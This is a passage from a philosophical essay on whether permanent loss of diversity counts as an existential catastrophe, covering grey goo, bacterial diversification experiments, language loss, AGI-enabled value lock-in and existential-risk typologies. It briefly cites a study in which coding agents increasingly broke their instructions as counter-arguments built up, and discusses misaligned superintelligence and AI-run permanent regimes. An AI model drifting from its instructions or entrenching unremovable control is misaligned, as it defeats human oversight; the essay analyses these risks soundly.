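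Extinction is also only one kind of loss. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that populations are shrinking and that different places are becoming more alike in the species they contain. A count of the world's species would not show either change.

### Starting from a single clone

Fossils show that variety returned from a small set of survivors, but a world of identical replicators would have to regain it from a single type. Bacteria can do this within days, as Rainey and Travisano (1998) demonstrated in *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*. They founded each population of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a single cell and grew it in a small vessel of broth, so any differences within a population came from mutation.

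In vessels left still, the bacteria diversified within three days and stayed diverse for the ten days of the experiment. The three main types were the ancestral "smooth" type, a "wrinkly spreader" that forms a mat on the surface, where oxygen is plentiful, and a "fuzzy spreader". In vessels that the researchers shook, which mixed the oxygen and food evenly, no new types appeared.

Rainey and Travisano then took ten populations that had become diverse and used each to start two new ones, one still and one shaken. The still populations kept their variety, while the shaken ones quickly lost most of theirs. When the shaking stopped, the variety returned.

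A further test showed why one type did not take over. The researchers mixed two types at a ratio of about 100 to 1, and the rare type increased its share in five of the six combinations. The wrinkly type, for example, does well while it is rare, but when it becomes common its mat grows too heavy and sinks.

Different places in the still vessels allowed different ways to live, and different foods can do the same. In later work, the same species diversified in well-mixed vessels that contained a complex mixture of foods. Organisms can also create opportunities for one another. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain, in shaken flasks with glucose as the main food. In one population, two types have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, partly because one feeds on acetate that the other releases.

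Existing types can also keep new ones from evolving. Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007), in *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*, introduced an undiversified strain into communities with different numbers of specialists. The more niches the residents occupied, the fewer new types the newcomer produced. This obstacle would matter less on a planet that replicators had stripped bare, because many niches would be empty.

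### Mutation among replicators

Freitas's figures for grey goo imply a final population of about 7×10^32 machines. If, purely for illustration, one copy in 10^11 carried a heritable change, about 7×10^21 machines would be changed. Nearly all the changes would break the machine or make no difference, but if one in a trillion were useful, about seven billion machines would have a useful change.

These changes would matter only if copying continued. Goo that could feed only on living matter would run out of food and stop copying itself, and the world would stay uniform. If the machines could run on sunlight and take one another apart for materials, a changed machine that ate its neighbours would have an almost unlimited supply of food. Its descendants might face defences, parasites and predators of their own, much as bacteria do.

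For active replicators to stay uniform, something would have to remove these changes, such as error correction. Each blueprint could include a check number calculated from the rest of the blueprint, and a machine would build a copy only if the number matched the rest. With a 128-bit check number, a random error would go undetected about once in 3×10^38 cases. Even if all 7×10^32 machines had damaged blueprints, the expected number of undetected errors would be about 0.000002.

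The checking mechanism is the weak point, because a machine with a broken checker could build from a faulty blueprint, and its descendants could then change freely. Designers could prevent this by making the blueprint unreadable unless the checker works, which is the purpose of the encryption Freitas and Merkle describe. Alternatively, other machines could find and destroy any that differed, but this would favour the changed machines that are hardest to find, so the detection would have to keep improving. Safeguards that stop a replicator from evolving into something more dangerous would also keep an escaped replicator from becoming anything more interesting.

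Evolution might produce new variety without restoring anything that humans value. A planet could fill with thousands of kinds of machine, none of which feels anything, as in Bostrom's mindless economy. Even on Earth, evolution took more than three billion years to produce creatures that enjoy music and friendship.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If all life on Earth were destroyed, he thinks there is still about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. Grey goo would leave only the second possibility. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the death of everything on Earth need not leave this region of space uniform for ever.

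### Languages

Human cultures also produce new types as they lose old ones. Ubykh, a language of the north-west Caucasus with more than 80 consonants, lost its last fluent speaker, Tevfik Esenç, in 1992. About a decade earlier, deaf children who met at new schools in Nicaragua were developing their own sign language. Someone who only counted languages would record no overall change. But Nicaraguan Sign Language does not bring back Ubykh's consonants or the stories people told in Ubykh.

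Linguists recorded Ubykh before Esenç died, so someone could still learn a good deal of it. A community can even revive a language that has long had no native speakers, as happened with Hebrew. But Hebrew had an enormous written literature, and millions of people had kept using it for prayer and study. Even so, the modern spoken language differs from the ancient one. Many other languages can't be revived because they disappeared without leaving a dictionary or recording.

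New languages could in principle keep forming as long as groups of people live somewhat apart. If everyone talked constantly to everyone else, new languages might stop forming, much as the new types of bacteria disappeared when Rainey and Travisano shook the vessels.

### How digital systems could prevent change

Societies have kept changing partly because people die, children disagree with their parents, and rivals overthrow rulers. A future run by digital systems might have none of these, and then a uniform society could last. Lock-in is a state of the world that persists for a very long time because something keeps it from changing.

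In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. They think an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

First, the institution has to preserve its values exactly. Written laws are ambiguous, and later generations reinterpret them. A digital mind could be stored whole and consulted about situations its makers never imagined. Error correction would keep the file intact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

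Those who carry out the institution's work must also stay loyal to these values. AI systems could do all of this work, so the institution would not have to rely on humans with their own aims. If a system's values began to shift as it learned from experience, the institution could load the original version and have it check the newer one. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

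Finally, nobody else can be strong enough to overthrow the institution. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone who might become a threat. Finnveden and colleagues make exceptions for alien civilisations and for usable resources eventually running out. They argue only that all this is possible, and leave open whether anyone would choose to do it.

MacAskill thinks some form of lock-in is reasonably likely to begin this century. He adds that rulers could live indefinitely, design a population that agrees with them, or alter their own minds so that their beliefs could never change. Lock-in also doesn't require a single world power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them permanently.

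He also argues that a regime could become permanent in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that is secure for 10 years uses the time to make itself secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. The table shows how much this depends on the regime becoming less likely to lose power as it becomes more entrenched. In each case, the regime starts with a 5% chance of losing power in its first decade.

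| Chance of lasting | Same risk every decade | Same risk per period, each twice as long as the last | Risk also halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.6% | 70% | 90% |
| 1 million years | almost 0 | 42% | 90% |
| 1 billion years | almost 0 | 25% | 90% |

A regime that faces even a small risk of losing power each decade will eventually fall unless it keeps reducing that risk. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on whether technology lets rulers keep doing so, which no regime in history has managed for long.

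### Doubts about lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Hanson rejects the idea that immortality leads to fixed values. He observes that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change. Software can also be copied forever, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that one power will take over the world, and expects that any power that did would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years.

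The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. An old program usually stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, while its own file stays the same. An institution that controlled its surroundings could keep them compatible with itself. Firms and nations change partly because new people keep joining them, and AGI would remove the need for new members. But Hanson's objection still partly holds, because an institution that learns must change in some respects. After a million years, the original mind might not understand the world well enough to judge whether its successors were still loyal.

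Today's AI systems drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave programming agents instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents broke these instructions more often as arguments against them built up in the text they were reading. This drift happens during a task and leaves the stored model unchanged, so restarting the agent removes it. Drift would be harder to deal with in a system whose experiences permanently changed it.

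Another difficulty is writing the values down. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are so complex and so largely implicit that no mathematical formula can capture them. That would defeat a plan to lock in a formula, but a stored mind can contain values that nobody has spelled out. Storage would also preserve any mistakes. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values in simulated conversations. At most 6.4% of these characters changed their values, but the spread of values across the population still came out distorted. A society of very stable minds could thus be less varied from the beginning than its designers intended.

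Lock-in can remove the processes that would otherwise replace lost types, but it doesn't have to produce uniformity. A permanent constitution could protect thousands of ways of life, and if different groups held different star systems forever, the galaxy would be both varied and locked in.

### New types and old ones

A world can regain all its measured diversity without recovering any of the types it lost. Suppose it has four equally common types, loses them all, and later has four equally common types again. The effective number of types is four both times. Pooling the two populations shows whether the old types have come back. If the types are the same, the pool's effective number is still four, but if the new types have nothing in common with the old ones, it is eight.

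In Rainey and Travisano's vessels, the main types could return because they were a few mutations away and the same niches were still open. After the dinosaurs died out, mammals eventually filled the niches for large animals, but evolution would have had to repeat a very long series of accidents to produce another *Triceratops*.

Whether it is better to bring back what was lost or to create something new depends on why one valued the variety. On the Saturation View, past types still count, so if a lost type had enough instances for its value to begin to saturate, a new type would add more than bringing the old one back. A person who loved Ubykh for its own sake would rather have Ubykh back, because no number of new languages would make up for losing it.

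## Whether this is a separate category of existential catastrophe

A permanent loss of variety is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys a large part of humanity's potential. The best-known lists of existential risks have no heading for lost variety, but they include uniform futures under several other headings.

### Uniform futures on existing lists

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A *bang* is a fairly sudden extinction. In a *crunch*, people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity appears but achieves only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a *whimper*, a posthuman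 civilisation gradually loses nearly everything worth having.

The classes of bang, shriek and whimper describe how and when a future goes wrong, so futures that end in much the same state can belong to different classes. Grey goo is a bang, whether somebody releases it deliberately or by accident. In his rough ranking, Bostrom listed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable bang. A badly programmed superintelligence causes a bang if it kills everyone, for example by turning the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. It causes a shriek if it takes over and builds a posthuman world around a faulty goal. The erosion of human values by competition is a whimper, and so is Hanson's race for the stars.

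"Narrow band" suggests sameness, and so do Bostrom's main examples of shrieks, in which one agent or a small group shapes everything: an upload that outgrows everyone else, a faulty AI, or an intolerant world government. But a narrow band might contain nearly all the value if the best things lay inside it. Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

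His paper also supports conflicting judgments of the happy monoculture, the future in which one excellent life repeats forever. If variety is a large part of what makes a future desirable, this future drastically curtails humanity's potential and so meets his definition. But everyone in it has a superb life, so it hardly counts as a misfortune on his scale of how badly a danger affects each person.

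Bostrom's 2013 paper replaced the four names with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Cremer and Kemp (2021) explain in *Democratising Risk* that these classes depend on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, and what happens afterwards. A uniform society would therefore count as permanent stagnation if it never reached maturity, and as flawed realisation if it did.

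In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia. One kind of dystopia he described is a world that its people want, even though it falls far short of what they could have achieved. The happy monoculture fits that description if it does fall far short.

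Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat existential catastrophe as three endpoints that can overlap: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They describe the state of the world using three dimensions (biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency). A happy monoculture whose members chose it, and could change it but never will, might do well on all three. But their general definition covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential, so such a future could meet it without reaching any of the endpoints. They present the three dimensions as an analytical choice, so a fourth could be added.

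Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, sorts dangers by severity, spread and duration. If the happy monoculture is a harm at all, it belongs in the same category as a permanent world dictatorship, because both are global, lasting and survivable. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, described the existential risks that people survive as permanent and severe reductions in quality of life, which would exclude the happy monoculture.

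### Collapse as a loss of complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined a different kind of disaster, societal collapse, as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. He used "complexity" to mean such things as a society's size and the number of distinct parts and specialised roles it has. A hunter-gatherer society may have a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations.

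Tainter did not think complexity was good in itself. Officials, armies and irrigation works solve problems, but each addition tends to use more resources and achieve less than the last, until many people would be better off without them. He thought this had happened in the later Western Roman Empire, where heavy taxes left many peasants with little reason to defend the state.

The collapses he describes affected particular societies, and complex societies later arose elsewhere or in the same places. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if people permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation, and add that a recovery need not restore the old institutions. The happy monoculture might involve no collapse, since each of its identical planets could have as many occupations as Earth.

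Complexity can also fall while diversity rises. As the Western Roman Empire broke up, its administration and long-distance trade shrank, but spoken Latin gradually split into several languages. Grey goo would be the opposite case, because the machines would be intricate but all alike. Anyone who proposes a category for "loss of complexity or diversity" therefore has to say which loss it covers.

### Survival and variety

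For diversity, it helps to separate what happens to humanity from what happens to variety.

| | Variety survives | Variety disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity survives** | A varied human future | The happy monoculture |
| **Humanity dies out** | A rich biosphere without people, or a varied AI civilisation | Grey goo |

Grey goo is worse than a human extinction that leaves most other mammals alive, if MacAskill is right that another species would probably rebuild civilisation after such an extinction. Listing both outcomes only as "extinction" obscures a large difference in how much welfare the future can be expected to hold.

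People disagree about how to classify a varied AI civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as existential because they assume it ends humanity's prospects, and they say anyone who allows for successors would have to revise this. Greaves thinks replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the new beings are intelligent and sentient. Even AI without feelings might avert a catastrophe by creating many other beings with good lives. But if the AI systems felt nothing and created nobody who did, their variety would matter little on most theories of value.

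The table also doesn't specify what varies. A planet could lose all its wildlife and still have thousands of human cultures, or its villages could all be identical but surrounded by forests with many kinds of birds. Grey goo would destroy every kind of variety on Earth, whereas the happy monoculture only has to lack variety among lives.

The happy monoculture is the only case in the table where lost variety is needed to explain what has gone wrong. The main ways of classifying uniform futures differ mostly in where they place this case.

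### Redundant, a subtype, a cause or distinct

The simplest position is that the category is redundant. Grey goo and the paperclip maximiser kill everyone, and Bostrom's competitive futures remove either consciousness or everything that makes life enjoyable. Extinction and lost welfare already explain why these outcomes are terrible. The happy monoculture involves neither, so someone who cares only about welfare can conclude that it isn't a catastrophe.

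The mathematics of overlapping endpoints supports part of this argument. Let $E$ be the event that at least one endpoint already on the list occurs, and $U$ the event that the future becomes permanently uniform. Adding $U$ to the list raises the total probability of existential catastrophe only by

$$P(U \text{ and not } E).$$

Suppose a uniform future has a 10% chance, and futures in which everyone dies make up nine-tenths of that chance. The new category then adds one percentage point. The argument against a separate category fails if any of the remaining uniform futures would be catastrophic, and that is what is in dispute.

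Lost variety might instead be a cause of catastrophe. Ord distinguishes existential risks from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. Torres similarly calls biodiversity loss and climate change "context risks", whose most significant effect is to change the danger from nearly every other risk. Both could worsen conflicts and start new ones. This view suits people who value variety only for its effects. It also fits the real cases best, since few people would say that the similarity of the plants in the 1970 maize blight was bad in itself.

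Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands human society and the Earth system well enough to separate direct risks neatly from risk factors. That is a reason to take present losses of variety seriously even if the risk they pose looks indirect, but it doesn't help explain what might be wrong with the happy monoculture. If that future is permanently safe, its uniformity causes no further harm, so anyone who treats loss of variety purely as a risk factor has to say that nothing is wrong with it.

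Treating the happy monoculture as a subtype of flawed realisation avoids that result for people who value variety. It needs no new class, and it leaves open whether the future is flawed. In his 2015 typology, Torres objects to listing "imperceptible" harms beside "endurable" ones, because an imperceptible harm is a mild endurable one. Listing uniform futures as a separate class beside flawed realisation could repeat that mistake. However, the subtype would not include grey goo, or a uniform society that stopped short of mature technology, so uniform endings would still be spread across several of Bostrom's classes.

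The best argument for a distinct category is that a happy, populous and permanent future could still lose most of its value because of how its lives relate to one another. In the happy monoculture, this happens even though no single life has anything wrong with it. Torres describes a different case, in which a superintelligence tries to abolish sadness by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains, leaving "euphoric zombies" unable to live meaningful lives. Those people would all be alike, but the treatment would be just as bad for one person alone.

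*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, rejects Bostrom's classification of genocide as a local disaster. It argues that genocide fits his own definition of an existential risk because the perpetrators try to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human. Such a loss can be permanent, but if one of 7,000 equally large and wholly distinct cultures disappeared, the effective number of cultures would fall by only 0.014%. That figure is almost no guide to how evil the killing was, since it would be just as evil if the victims' neighbours had a nearly identical culture.

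On balance, the happy monoculture fits better under "flawed realisation", because having an unusual flaw doesn't put it in a different class. It is more useful to record how much variety every outcome has, as in the table, than to list loss of variety as a separate outcome. Neither choice determines whether the happy monoculture is bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

### How much value has to be lost

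Greaves gives a definition that makes this precise. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. If we set the value after such an extinction at zero, the condition is

$$\frac{V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}} > \alpha.$$

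Greaves suggests 90% for $\alpha$ but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She mostly has welfare in mind, though she allows that a large enough loss of another kind of value could count.

Suppose humanity was certain to reach a varied future with 600 units of welfare, but an event leads to a happy monoculture instead. The table compares the total view with MacAskill's nine-cell model of the Saturation View. The last row assumes a much larger space of equally valuable types, of which the varied future fully realises 1,000 and the monoculture fully realises one.

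| Theory of value | Varied future | Monoculture | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, equal welfare | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| Total view, copies twice as happy | 600 | 1,200 | a gain of 100% |
| Nine cells, edge type | 8.85 | 5.94 | 33% |
| Nine cells, corner type | 8.85 | 3.97 | 55% |
| Many types | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

Valuing variety is therefore not enough to make uniformity an existential catastrophe. A monoculture of an edge type loses a third of the value, which is below both the 50% and 90% thresholds. A monoculture of a corner type meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. The happy monoculture clearly qualifies only if each type can achieve no more than a tiny fraction of the possible value, as MacAskill believes.

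On the total view, a monoculture of doubly happy people is far better than the varied future, so it would count as an "existential eucatastrophe" under Greaves's framework. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested the term for events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Two people who agree on every fact about an event could therefore disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe or an existential eucatastrophe.

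The result also depends on what people expected beforehand. If the corner-type monoculture already had a 50% chance of happening, the expected value before the event was about 6.41, and the monoculture's arrival destroys only 38% of that. If a civilisation becomes uniform gradually, there might never be a single event that destroys half of the remaining value. Greaves considers an alternative definition that compares the objective chances at two dates, which could cover a slow decline if the dates were far enough apart.

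### Whose values the definition contains

Many people would not accept any of the theories in the table. Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential definitions of existential risk rest on unrepresentative beliefs: that people should aim at enhanced, posthuman lives, that more total well-being is always better, and that effects on the far future should often determine what we do now. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories that includes the total view.

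Cremer and Kemp give the example of a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that unintuitive. They also think that leaving "potential" undefined, as Ord does, can hide values instead of removing them. For instance, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a loss of potential, but someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not.

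A definition of existential catastrophe that included the loss of variety would still depend on a contested view of what is valuable. If only total welfare counts, a happy monoculture is not a catastrophe. Calling it one assumes that variety matters apart from welfare, which most defenders of the total view reject. A believer who hopes that all of humanity will one day share a single faith would not see that outcome as a catastrophe either, even if it made people's lives much more alike.

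Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot know which risks to reduce until they know what they are trying to protect. The objection is weaker for variety than for most contested goods, because variety is also a useful hedge while people decide what matters.

Cremer and Kemp recommend separating dangers that threaten humanity under a wide range of values from those that depend on a particular idea of its potential. By that standard, grey goo belongs in the first group and the happy monoculture in the second. Separating them would stop a disputed moral theory from being presented as a finding about risk, though it would not settle which values are correct.

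### Causes and remedies

A separate category would be more useful if loss of complexity or diversity had its own causes and remedies. Most of its causes can also lead to other catastrophes. Replicators and misaligned AI can kill everyone, and competition can destroy happiness as well as variety. The exception is the successful pursuit of welfare, whether by a whole civilisation or by each of its members. An AI that faithfully maximised total happiness could cause such a loss, and work to prevent pandemics or asteroid strikes would not reduce that risk.

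The remedies are more distinctive. Seed banks and archives preserve types that might otherwise disappear, and agreements between groups could keep some ways of life apart. But a type protected from extinction may still lose its share of the future. Bostrom discusses "hobbyists", people who spend some of their resources on things they value that bring no competitive advantage. With secure property rights, hobbyists could keep everything they own while faster-growing rivals took nearly all the new resources. Bostrom thinks this too could be a whimper if the lost potential were great enough, and he suggests that taxing the rivals could keep hobbyists competitive.

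Remedies that add complexity could cause new problems. In a 2020 paper on what he calls the fragile world hypothesis, David Manheim argues that a certain type of complexity makes civilisation fragile, and that growing fragility might be inevitable. Suppose a society needs all 100 of its systems to work, and each has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year. If they fail independently, the society's chance of avoiding a breakdown that year is about 90%. With 1,000 such systems, the chance falls to about 37%.

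This worry conflicts with the case for complexity more than with the case for diversity. Ten regions that each grow their own food in their own way are more diverse than a single global supply chain, though they may be less complex. They are also less likely to all starve at once. A society might therefore become safer by reducing the connections between its parts while keeping the parts different.

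Treating the happy monoculture as an existential catastrophe could also distort decisions. Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. Suppose a cautious plan has a 5% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to the corner-type monoculture, worth 45% as much as the varied future. A bold plan has a 60% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to the varied future. If losing 55% of the value counts as existential, the cautious plan has no chance of an okay outcome and the bold plan has a 40% chance, so someone following maxipok would choose the bold plan. But the cautious plan has the higher expected value, at 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43 against 0.40. Someone who puts the happy monoculture in the same category as extinction should still track how much worse extinction is.

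### Whether anyone could measure it

Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, without words such as "value" or "desirable". She is not convinced this would be an improvement, but the idea works better for lost variety than for existential catastrophe in general. Researchers could define a "permanent diversity collapse" as a fall in the effective number of types below some fraction of its earlier level, with no realistic prospect of recovery. People with different moral views could then agree that a collapse had happened but disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

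Such a definition would need a threshold, a method of scoring similarity and evidence that the loss is permanent. Biologists could try to supply these for species, and linguists for languages. But there are no agreed similarity scores for lives and experiences, so the definition is hardest to apply to the happy monoculture, the only case that the other categories do not already cover.
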